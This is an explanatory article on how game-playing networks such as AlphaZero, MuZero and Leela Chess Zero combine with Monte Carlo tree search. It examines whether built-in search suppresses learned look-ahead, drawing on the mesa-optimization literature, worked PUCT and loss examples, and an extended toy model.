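# Whether hard-coded tree search suppresses learned look-ahead in game-playing networks

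## How a game-playing network and a tree search work together

Programs that play chess or Go above human level judge positions and search through the moves that could follow. In AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and in the programs descended from it, a neural network judges the positions and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) searches the moves. Programmers wrote the search code, but the network is produced by training, and nobody specifies how it gets from the board to its answer. A network could in principle also learn to look ahead within its own layers, and AI safety researchers have asked whether a ready-made search outside the network makes that less likely.

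### Policy and value

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each time they started from random parameters and gave the program only the rules. For a position s the network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The vector p holds a probability for each legal move, and the part of the network that produces it is the policy network. The number v runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win and estimates the result of the game for the player to move; it comes from the value network. The two parts share most of their layers. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the position through the layers from input to output, yields both.

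### One simulation, step by step

The search builds a tree whose root is the position on the board and whose branches are moves. For every move a in the tree, the program stores a prior P(a), which is the policy network's probability for that move; a visit count N(a), which is the number of times the search has followed the move; and Q(a), which is the average value of the positions found beyond it, from the perspective of the player making the move. Each simulation normally adds one position to the tree.

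It begins with selection. From the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, does the same in the position that results, and carries on until it steps off the edge of the tree. The scoring rule is PUCT (predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees), which Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives as

PUCT(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

N_total is the number of visits to the position where the move is being chosen, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly as the search tries others, so the search eventually tries every move with a nonzero prior.

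In the expansion step, the program next adds the new position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move and all visit counts at zero. In the evaluation step, it runs the network once on that position, using p as the priors for the new entries and v as the position's value. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result from the rules instead of v. In backup, the last step of the simulation, the program carries the value back along the path to the root. It adds one to N for every move on the way and updates each Q, flipping the value's sign at each level because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

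AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. In match play, it chose the move with the most visits at the root. The visit count is more reliable than the average value, Q, because a move tried once may have a high Q due to a single bad evaluation. The visit counts are also the training target for the policy network.

The name "Monte Carlo" is left over from an older method, which judged a position by playing random moves from it. AlphaZero uses a value network instead, as OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, a documentation page from a software library for games research, explains. Older chess engines use minimax, which assumes the best reply by each side and passes only that reply's value upward, while AlphaZero averages all the evaluations below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because their occasional large errors tend to cancel, whereas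 minimax can carry the largest error to the root. The average still moves toward the minimax answer as the search visits the best replies more often.

### An example with three moves

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, through B 0.5 and through C −0.4. In a real search, these values would shift as the tree grew. The constant c is 1, and Q is 0 for a move without visits, as in AlphaZero. The root starts with one visit, from the evaluation that supplied the priors.

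| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.22 | B |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.24 | B |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.26 | B |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.28 | A |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.30 | B |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.32 | B |

The first two visits go to A, almost entirely because of its prior. A's exploration term then shrinks enough that the search tries B on the third visit, which returns 0.5 and sharply raises B's score. After ten visits, A has 3, B has 7 and C has none, although the network's priors were 60 percent for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. The search first tries C on the 33rd visit. After 800 visits, B has about 95 percent of them.

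How soon this happens depends a good deal on the prior. Had the policy network given B a probability of 0.01 and C the remaining 0.39, the search would have made roughly two hundred visits before first trying B. A good policy network therefore saves the search a great deal of work. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, yet AlphaZero lost none of their hundred games.

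### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position a move leads to, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules inside the tree with a learned model. In its system, MuZero, a representation function turns the board into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate move and computes the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from each hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

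The tree in MuZero thus consists of hidden states, and training does not require them to contain enough information to reconstruct the board position. The program rules out illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in play. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go, and the same algorithm also learned to play 57 Atari games.

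MuZero's search hardly changed. It selects and expands nodes and backs up values as described above, with a slightly more elaborate exploration coefficient that rises from 1.25 to only about 1.29 after 800 visits. MuZero learns the model it searches in, but the search procedure is still hand-written code.

### Leela Chess Zero

Most of the research on what such networks compute internally uses Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess whose networks anyone can download. The engine is a program that loads one of these networks and runs MCTS with it. The network can also choose moves without tree search. Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* lists a setting in which the engine evaluates the current position once and plays the policy network's top move.

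Leela's early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. In a convolutional network, each square takes in information from its neighbors, layer by layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1. This is awkward in chess, where a bishop can cross the board in one move, so the project switched to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A language model splits text into tokens, and Leela's transformers treat each of the 64 squares as a token. Components called attention heads pass information directly between any two squares. This layout also helps researchers because every square keeps its own set of internal numbers, called activations, at every layer.

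Two of these transformers, T82 and BT4, come up repeatedly. T82 has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. It was the project's strongest officially supported network when Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) began the work reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which most later studies build on. BT4, from February 2024, is stronger and has 15 layers, 32 heads per layer and 191 million parameters. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* names a version of BT4 as the network the project enters in engine competitions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela with transformer networks has beaten Stockfish to win a cup and two other events of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

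Elo ratings measure relative playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings determines their expected scores. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 percent. Monroe and colleagues give a rough range from 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, so a rating from one pool does not carry over to another.

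### Search outside the network and search inside it

AlphaZero, MuZero and Leela use MCTS as an external search, meaning a hand-written procedure that runs outside the network and calls it many times for each move. Whether the network does anything similar within a single call is a separate question that requires separate terms.

Part of that vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A training method such as gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones with a low error, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained model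 also runs an optimization process of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network and the algorithm it implements, not to a second agent hidden inside.

MCTS also meets the definition of an optimizer, since it searches for high-value moves. But programmers wrote that search, so its presence does not make the network a mesa-optimizer. Strong play does not show that the network is one either, because Hubinger and colleagues define optimization by a system's internal structure. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably without searching for anything. A network might likewise play strong chess by using a very large number of learned patterns, without searching.

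Learned look-ahead is computation inside one forward pass that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Internal search also requires the network to compare several lines of play. In a puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their running example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides. Suppose the policy network puts most of its probability on the knight move. This is pattern recognition if the cause is the position's resemblance to many others in which a sacrifice near the king worked, and no layer represents the rook move. If the activations do represent the rook's arrival on h4, and the high probability of the knight move depends on that representation, the network has looked ahead along one line. For internal search, it would also have to compute where some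 other first move leads, such as a retreat of the same knight, and favor the sacrifice because its line ends better.

Only this last case clearly fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer. A network that follows one promising line to its end has looked ahead, but it has not chosen that line by comparing its score with the scores of other lines.

To tell these cases apart, researchers interfere with part of the network's computation and measure how much the probability of the correct move falls. They usually report the change in log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A drop of 2 takes a move from 50 percent to 12 percent, or from 90 percent to 55 percent.

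## The prediction that built-in search reduces the need for learned search

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues discussed the conditions under which training is likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. Under the heading "Hard-coded optimization", they considered the arrangement that AlphaZero uses, in which programmers write the optimization algorithm and the network supplies only the objective by which the algorithm ranks its candidates. They argued that the stronger this explicit optimization is, the less optimization the learned model needs to do implicitly. They were more cautious about MCTS, writing that building it in "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers" because it reduces the need for any optimization that the programmers did not write themselves.

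A later passage in the paper is about as cautious, stating that built-in optimization could remove "some of the incentives" for mesa-optimization. The paper never claims that a network inside a tree search will not search, and it reports no experiments. It predicts mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. It also says that identifying a mesa-optimizer would be hard, because researchers could see little of what networks compute and had no precise general definition of an optimizer.

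AlphaZero fits the description only loosely. Its value network supplies something like an objective, since MCTS favors moves that lead to highly valued positions. Its policy network instead predicts which moves the search will favor. The argument therefore applies better to the value network than to the policy network, although the two share most of their layers.

### Chess without a search

The same paper separately discusses networks that have no search to rely on. Its example is a deep Q-network (DQN), which computes a value for every available action in one pass and takes the action with the highest value. If a DQN could be trained to play chess well, the paper says, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". Chess branches so quickly that most positions in a game are new. A heuristic fixed during training has to work in all of them, whereas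 a search works out an answer for the position on the board. A tree search guided by heuristics is also a compact way to play well across positions, and according to the paper, training should favor compact solutions.

Both claims rest on the assumption that good chess requires a certain amount of search, whether the network or the hard-coded algorithm does it. But one claim could be true without the other. Networks that play without search might learn to search, while networks inside MCTS learn to do so just as much. It is also possible that neither kind learns to search.

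Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of the paper on an online forum, as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where one commenter disputed the remark about chess. The commenter pointed out that with unlimited time and memory, a DQN could become a lookup table that stores the best move for every position. Hubinger and colleagues added a footnote limiting the claim to reasonable computational constraints. But the commenter also doubted the idea behind the claim, and expected that a large enough network with enough training could play chess well using only a very large set of learned heuristics. The commenter argued that adding a small hand-written search would still improve any such player, so the best program for a given amount of computation would probably combine the two. On that view, AlphaZero's design isn't evidence that heuristics alone are inadequate for chess.

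Another participant answered with a game in which heuristics seem useless. The players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a standard cryptographic function, SHA-256, scrambles the string. The first player wins if the string's first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. The game can go 1,024 ways, and a player can't tell from the string which of them win without computing them. The commenter accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, a term the commenter could not yet define. Chess presumably lies between this game and tic-tac-toe, which can be solved with a few simple rules.

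### Early guesses about AlphaZero's network

In this discussion, Hubinger wrote that it was unclear how much search AlphaZero's policy network did internally. He suspected that it did some despite the built-in MCTS, and that it would have to do more to match the full program's strength on its own. In his view, heuristics alone play fairly well, adding some optimization improves play, and adding more improves it further. The commenter expected the opposite trend. If the current network did perform something like a tree search, a larger one with the same training might stop doing so, because it would have room for enough heuristics.

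Steve Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, guessed the opposite about AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A Mesa-Optimization Perspective on AI Valence and Moral Patienthood*. He suspected, but could not prove, that a single run through the network did not contain its own planner. One reason was that "there seems to be no incentive for that", since the program already had a planner. The other was that he doubted residual networks, the type of convolutional network that AlphaZero also uses, could do something so complicated. The exchange also includes the opposing point that a value network that learns to predict the outcomes of games played with MCTS seems more likely to do some sort of search itself.

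Only the first of Byrnes's reasons involves external search. If residual networks cannot search, they will not search with or without MCTS, so the absence of search inside AlphaGo would not be evidence for or against the 2019 prediction.

Game-playing networks can probably learn to do some search within their own layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from a training program for alignment researchers, points out that in residual networks and transformers each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers can read. An early layer could add the result of a possible move, and a later layer could evaluate it. This would allow a search of limited depth, but the network could not search for longer when a position required it.

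In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger guessed that most networks of the time did not have the internal structure of an optimizer. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. He thought it probably consisted of many heuristics with little search. He thus suspected some learned search in the chess network, which had built-in tree search, but not much in OpenAI Five, which had no built-in search. This is compatible with the 2019 prediction because Dota 2 and chess are very different tasks. Comparing systems that also differ in other ways reveals little about the effect of built-in search.

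### The toy model

The paper comes closest to deriving the prediction with a small model of when it is useful for a trained network to do its own optimization. The model measures optimization power in bits. Each bit halves a set of possibilities, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. A participant in the forum discussion suggested applying this measure to gradient descent by asking what fraction of possible parameter settings have an error as low as the trained network's. If only one in 1,024 does, training has supplied ten bits.

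Two processes can supply these bits. The base optimizer can tune the network's responses during training, or the trained network can work out a response when it meets a particular situation. Hubinger and colleagues write the best division of labor as

x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

with these symbols:

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which requires a completely different policy.
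- P is the total optimization power of the base optimizer, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the trained network applies in each situation when it runs.
- f(x) is the part of P that the base optimizer must spend to produce a network capable of x.
- x* is the value of x that makes the whole expression largest ("argmax" means exactly this). The expression is the total optimization power available in each situation.

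The base optimizer uses f(x) of its total P on the network's ability to optimize, which leaves P − f(x) for direct tuning. It has to spread this remainder over N situations, so the remainder is divided by N. The network's own contribution x is not divided, because the network optimizes afresh in each situation.

The paper has no numerical example, so suppose that P is 1,000, N is 20 and f(x) is x². A network without any optimization of its own gets 1,000/20 = 50 bits per situation. At x = 10, building the ability costs 100 bits, tuning supplies 900/20 = 45, and the total is 55. This is the best available, because at x = 10 one more bit of learned optimization costs about 20 bits of training, which is just what it takes to give each of the 20 situations one more bit of tuning. In general, the best x is where the slope of the cost curve equals the number of situations:

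f′(x) = N

With only 2 situations, the best x is 1 and the gain over pure tuning is half a bit. With 60 situations, the best x is 30, and learned optimization raises the total from about 17 bits to about 32. This illustrates the paper's point about diverse environments and is why the paper predicted pressure toward learned search in a game like chess.

They described the model as a toy with many questionable simplifying assumptions, and forum readers identified some of them. One commenter objected to the assumption that f(x) does not depend on the environment, and argued that a good optimizer must contain knowledge of its domain or it will repeat work that training has already done. Hubinger agreed that f(x) varies with the environment, but thought this mattered less than how much optimization different environments need. Another reader pointed out that different tasks often do not require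 distinct policies, citing GPT-2, a language model that does well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. The same applies to chess, where what a network learns about knight forks in one position is useful in millions of others, so the effective N is much smaller than the number of positions.

### Adding an external search to the model

This formula does not include external search. The extension below is not part of the paper, and it shows that the paper's prediction needs a premise that is missing from the toy model.

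If a hand-written search contributes s bits in every situation, whatever the network does, the quantity to maximize becomes (P − f(x))/N + x + s. Because s is constant, it doesn't change the best x. With s = 30 and the numbers above, the total is 80 bits at x = 0 and 85 at x = 10, so x* is still 10. Under this assumption, the search doesn't reduce the benefit of learning to optimize.

Diminishing returns alone do not change this. The five bits between 80 and 85 may be worth far less than the five between 50 and 55, but x = 10 is still best as long as more bits are better.

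The result does change under the premise that improving beyond a certain level of performance brings no benefit. If 55 bits per situation are enough, a network without external search needs x = 10 to get there. With s = 30, it has 80 bits at x = 0, and even a search worth only 5 bits would suffice. The paper's verbal argument seems to rely on a premise like this, because it begins from the optimization power needed "to consistently achieve a certain level of performance", and how strong the learned optimization "needs to be" can only be judged relative to such a level. The formula, by contrast, maximizes performance without any upper limit.

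Even then, x = 0 and x = 10 both pass the threshold, so something else has to favor x = 0. Learned search could have a disadvantage that the formula leaves out, or training could start from a network without search and stop changing it once it performs well enough. The paper mentions one such disadvantage, a penalty on computing time, which would favor heuristics prepared in advance. But in a network with a fixed number of layers, a forward pass takes the same time whatever the layers compute. The disadvantage would have to be something else, for example that layers used for look-ahead are not available for recognizing patterns.

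AlphaZero's training may not have a level of strength that counts as enough. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so strength that won games earlier in training may not win them later. Chess itself could still impose a limit, since two players who make no serious mistakes will usually draw.

Suppression can also occur without a threshold if learned and external search do some of the same work. The external contribution then depends on x, and the best x satisfies

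f′(x) = N · (1 + s′(x))

where s′(x) is the change in the external search's contribution for each extra bit of learned optimization. The table uses the same P, N and f(x) as before.

| Contribution of external search, in bits | Best x | Total at the best x | Total at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 30, whatever the network does | 10 | 85 | 80 |
| 30 − x/2 | 5 | 81.25 | 80 |
| 30 − x | 0 | 80 | 80 |
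| 30 + x/2 | 15 | 91.25 | 80 |

If MCTS would have found half of what the network works out anyway, the best x falls from 10 to 5. It falls to zero only if MCTS would have found all of it. In the last row, a better network makes MCTS more effective, so external search increases the benefit of learned search and the best x rises to 15.

Chess examples suggest that built-in search and learned look-ahead can both duplicate and help each other. If a position contains a forced checkmate in two moves, and the policy network gives the first move a fair probability without having calculated the mate, MCTS will probably find it within a few hundred visits. A network that had also calculated the mate would add little. If the winning move is instead a sacrifice that looks bad, and the network gives it a probability of 1 percent, MCTS may make about two hundred visits before trying it once, as the example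 with three moves showed. A network that had calculated why the sacrifice works would direct the search to it immediately. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a 2026 paper on training such programs with little computing power, describes this as a cycle in which better predictions guide later searches toward more useful continuations.

The value network can help in a similar way. MCTS often stops in the middle of an exchange of pieces, where counting material would be misleading. If the value network can predict how the exchange will end, each branch in effect reaches a few moves further. AlphaZero evaluates hundreds of positions for every move, so this benefit would apply many times per move.

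The toy model cannot settle how these effects balance, which is an empirical question. It also treats external search only as an aid during play. In Leela, however, the policy network is trained to match the search's visit counts, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes, and looking ahead may help it do so.

### What would count against the prediction

The strong reading of the prediction is that a network trained to work with an external search contains no learned look-ahead. One well-established counterexample would refute this. Researchers would have to interfere with the network and show that its choice of the correct current move depends much more on activations that represent a later move than on comparable activations elsewhere. The 2019 paper does not make this strong claim, and Hubinger's guess about AlphaZero contradicts the claim. Byrnes came closest to it, but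 his suspicion was about a planner inside the network, which is closer to internal search than to look-ahead. A network that followed one promising line of moves to its end would refute the strong reading, but Byrnes could still be right.

On the weak reading, such a network learns less look-ahead than it would have without the external search. The phrase "might decrease" suggests this reading, which is much harder to test because it compares an actual network with one that may not exist. Leela's networks could contain a lot of look-ahead and still have less than they would have learned without MCTS. Evidence against the weak reading would require a second network of similar size and architecture that learned chess without MCTS. The weak reading would be less plausible if the network trained with MCTS looked ahead as much as the second network or more.

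Such a comparison would still mix two effects, because removing MCTS from training also removes the targets it supplies. A cleaner experiment would train two groups of networks on the same data, then select the networks that play best without MCTS from one group and those that play best with 800 evaluations per move from the other. If MCTS makes learned look-ahead less useful, the networks selected for playing with MCTS should contain less of it. Another useful experiment would damage the look-ahead in one network and measure how much playing strength it loses with and without MCTS. If the loss nearly disappeared with MCTS running, that would mean MCTS largely duplicates what the learned look-ahead does, as in the middle rows of the table.

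Finding no look-ahead in Leela would only weakly support either reading, because there are other reasons to expect none, and they apply with or without a search outside the network. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves noted that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. They also expected search to be harder to learn for models that cannot store intermediate results from one step to the next. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* adds that if a network with n layers could run only n steps of MCTS, it would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, another forum post, argues that training favors search much less than most people believe.

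To refute the remark about search-free chess, researchers would need a different kind of counterexample, a network of reasonable size that plays well in a single pass without doing anything like a tree search internally. The network's performance alone would not show whether it searches. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as playing well. Otherwise, a defender of the remark could always reply that a slightly stronger network would have had to search.

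It is also unclear how much would count as "something like a tree search". *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares such networks to a grandmaster with one second for a move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis. The post predicts that networks trained on chess will use heuristics that contain pieces of search, rather than repeating one procedure as MCTS does. The prediction would fail if researchers found successive layers repeating the same operation on one candidate move after another. If it holds, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a network searches. The definition in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* is then more useful because it makes search a matter of degree. A process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. By that measure, a network that looks far ahead along a single line is hardly searching,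 and does much less of it than one that compares five first moves but looks only two moves ahead.

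## How search results become the network's training target

AlphaZero and Leela train the policy network on the search's visit counts, so external search can promote learned look-ahead as well as suppress it.

### The training loop

In each position of a self-play game, AlphaZero records how many visits each move received at the root. A move's share of these visits becomes its target probability:

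π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b)

In the example with three moves, A received three of the ten visits and B received seven, so the targets would be 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. Early in each game, the program draws its moves at random from this distribution, which keeps the games varied. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so the search occasionally tries moves to which the policy network gives a low probability.

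When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each stored example consists of a position, its visit shares π and z. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to bring its policy p closer to π and its value v closer to z. The next games use the updated network inside the same search code.

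The loop works only if the search chooses better moves than the policy network does alone. It usually does, because it visits the moves with the highest values most often. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the condition that the value estimates inside the search must be accurate enough. At the start of training, these estimates are nearly useless, except where the search reaches the end of a game and the rules determine the result.

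### The loss and its gradient

For a single position, training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value network. The middle term is the visit-count loss, a cross-entropy that measures how badly the probability distribution p predicts the distribution π. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term discourages large parameters, and its constant c is unrelated to the exploration constant in PUCT.

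The network produces p by computing a score h(a) for each legal move and converting the scores into probabilities with p(a) = e^h(a) / Σ_b e^h(b). Substituting this into the visit-count loss, and using the fact that the targets sum to 1, gives

L = −Σ_a π(a) h(a) + ln Σ_b e^h(b)

The derivative with respect to the score of one move is then very simple:

∂L/∂h(a) = p(a) − π(a)

Gradient descent raises the score of any move that the search visited more often than the policy network predicted and lowers the scores of the others, in proportion to the error.

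Suppose White has only four legal moves, and one is a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate two moves later, as in the puzzle with the rook on h4. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Move | Policy network, p | Visits | Target, π | p − π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice | 0.05 | 640 | 0.80 | −0.75 |
| Rook move | 0.60 | 96 | 0.12 | +0.48 |
| Knight retreat | 0.25 | 48 | 0.06 | +0.19 |
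| Pawn move | 0.10 | 16 | 0.02 | +0.08 |

The policy network ranked the sacrifice last, but the search tried it, reached the mate, and used most of its remaining visits on that move. The sacrifice accounts for 2.40 of the visit-count loss of 2.59. Even a perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.68, because the target is spread over four moves. If training could subtract the amounts in the last column directly from the four scores, the probability of the sacrifice would rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent in one step. In practice, training changes parameters that affect every other position too, so progress on any one position is slower.

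The value network learns from the same game. If it had predicted −0.2 and White won, its squared error would be 1.44, and training would raise its estimate for this position and similar ones.

### Why the target rewards looking ahead

The search needed 800 network evaluations to produce these visit counts, and the policy network has to predict them in one. A 15-layer network therefore has to approximate with 15 layers of computation what took the search 12,000. Much of the search's computation went into moves it rejected, but the network still has to predict the counts without trying the moves on a board.

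Memorizing this one position would help very little, and recognizing the general pattern, a knight sacrifice near the king, would help only in part. Suppose a second position looks almost the same, but a black bishop guards h4, so the sacrifice just loses a knight and gets 2 percent of the search's visits instead of 80. A network that cannot distinguish the two positions would minimize its average loss by predicting 41 percent for the sacrifice in both. Counting only the sacrifice against all other moves combined, that loss would be 0.68, compared with 0.30 for a network that predicts each target correctly.

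The network can achieve the lower loss only if its output depends on whether the rook can safely reach h4 two moves later. Computing that within the forward pass would be learned look-ahead. However, the loss depends only on the output, so a network that stored a rule about knights, open files and unguarded squares would do equally well on these two positions. Look-ahead has the advantage only when there are too many such rules to store.

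The target also becomes harder to match as the network improves. Once the policy network gives the sacrifice a high probability, the search finds the mate within a few visits and can use the rest to explore longer lines, whose results become part of later targets. This continues until the search no longer corrects the network's output.

The network can also fail to learn a good move because the search never tries it. If move B in the three-move example had a prior of 0.1 percent, it would get none of the 800 visits. Its target would be zero, and training would lower its probability further, even though B was the best move. The noise at the root is partly meant to prevent this.

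Visit counts are also not quite the right target for a network that will play alone. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call them a "noisy proxy" for the move most likely to win without search. A sacrifice that wins only if the player then finds several precise moves suits a program that will search again on its next turn, but it may lose for a network without search. A program playing with search also reaches different positions from those the network reaches alone, so the network gets little practice with the consequences of its own mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained a Leela network further on games it played without search. Other researchers have tested whether the training target causes networks to forget puzzles.

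### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

The idea of repeatedly training a network on the results of a search that uses the same network predates AlphaZero. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The search is the expert and the network is its apprentice. The network learns to imitate the search, the search improves by using the newly trained network as a guide, and the cycle repeats.

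They tested the method on Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. The initial expert, an MCTS without a neural network, ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions largely by playing random moves to the end of the game. The apprentice was a convolutional network with 13 layers plus an output layer. After training on about 400,000 of the expert's decisions, it played without search and won 87 of 162 games against the expert.

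This shows that one forward pass can match thousands of simulations, though this expert was fairly weak because random games are a poor guide to a position's value. The network had seen the expert's choices in hundreds of thousands of positions, so it could have done well by recognizing good shapes on the board, which the expert had to rediscover for each move. Anthony and colleagues measured the network's strength but did not examine how it chose its moves.

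The experiment also compared two training targets. One network learned to predict only the expert's chosen move, and another learned the full distribution of search visits. They predicted the expert's move correctly about equally often, but the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to how the loss treats close decisions. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so a network that prefers the wrong one is penalized only slightly. It can therefore give up some accuracy in these positions to gain accuracy where the choice matters.

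Using the apprentice to guide the search helped far more than running more simulations. A search guided by the best apprentice won 97 percent of its games against the original expert, while the original expert with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent. Later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds. They also improved faster and became stronger than networks that started from the same point but continued training with REINFORCE, which learns from game results without any search.

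DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation for training as they did. To reduce computation, they trained their value network on games the apprentice played without search, whereas AlphaGo Zero's learned from games played with search, as AlphaZero's does. AlphaGo Zero also accepted a new network only if it beat the old one. Silver and colleagues dropped this test in AlphaZero, which always plays with the latest parameters.

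### What the visit counts optimize

PUCT was designed by hand, so it is not obvious why the resulting visit counts should be a good training target. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. The solution is the distribution y over moves that maximizes

Σ_a Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

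The first part is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the policy network's distribution p, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. For n visits and m legal moves, λ equals c√n / (m + n), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. As a result, y stays close to p after a short search and depends mainly on the values found by the search after a long one.

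In the example with three moves, the exact solution after ten visits is about 29 percent for A, 67 for B and 4 for C, compared with actual visit shares of 30, 70 and 0. After 800 visits, both the solution and the search give B about 95 percent. The match is poorer when there are few visits and many moves, because visits come in whole numbers and new information takes time to change the counts. Grill and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on the exact solution instead of the visit shares and found a large benefit in the Atari game *Ms. Pacman* with 5 simulations per move. With 50 simulations, changing the training target made no noticeable difference.

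Each round of training moves the policy network toward moves with higher values, by an amount that depends on how long the search runs. This is a form of policy optimization, which many programs without search also use to learn. The tree search improves the estimates of Q by including the consequences of later moves. If the search looked only one move ahead, the visit counts would still be an improved policy, but they would contain no more information about the future than the value network provides.

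### Two opposing effects

External search can affect learned look-ahead in two opposing ways. The 2019 prediction is based on the substitution effect, in which external search does work during play that the network would otherwise have to do, making look-ahead inside the network less useful. In the teaching effect, external search encourages look-ahead by supplying training targets that a network matches better if it looks ahead.

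They also affect the network through different mechanisms. The teaching effect acts at every training step through the visit-count loss, which does not account for the search that will run during play. If a policy network assigns a winning sacrifice a probability of 5 percent, its loss is the same whether or not a search would later correct the error, so gradient descent does not push the network to rely on the search for that correction.

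The substitution effect occurs only if networks are selected by how well they play with search. Gradient descent would select them this way if programmers trained the network directly on the strength of the whole program, as the toy model in effect assumes. In AlphaZero's method, people have to do the selecting. They may choose an architecture or a finished network by testing it with the search running. This pressure is much weaker than a gradient over millions of training steps, because people compare only a few networks.

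The table shows what each effect predicts for learned look-ahead, compared with a similar network that has no external search at any stage.

| Where external search runs | Example | Substitution effect | Teaching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training only | A Leela network that plays by itself | No change | More look-ahead |
| In play only | A network trained on human games and then used in MCTS | Less look-ahead | No change |
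| In both | AlphaZero, or Leela in engine competitions | Less look-ahead | More look-ahead |
| In neither | A DQN that plays chess | No change | No change |

If the teaching and substitution effects are both real, look-ahead should be most common in networks that had search only in training and least common in those that have it only in play. Networks with search in both training and play could have more or less look-ahead than networks with search in neither, depending on which effect is larger. The weak reading of the 2019 prediction concerns this comparison, in which the teaching effect could hide the substitution effect.

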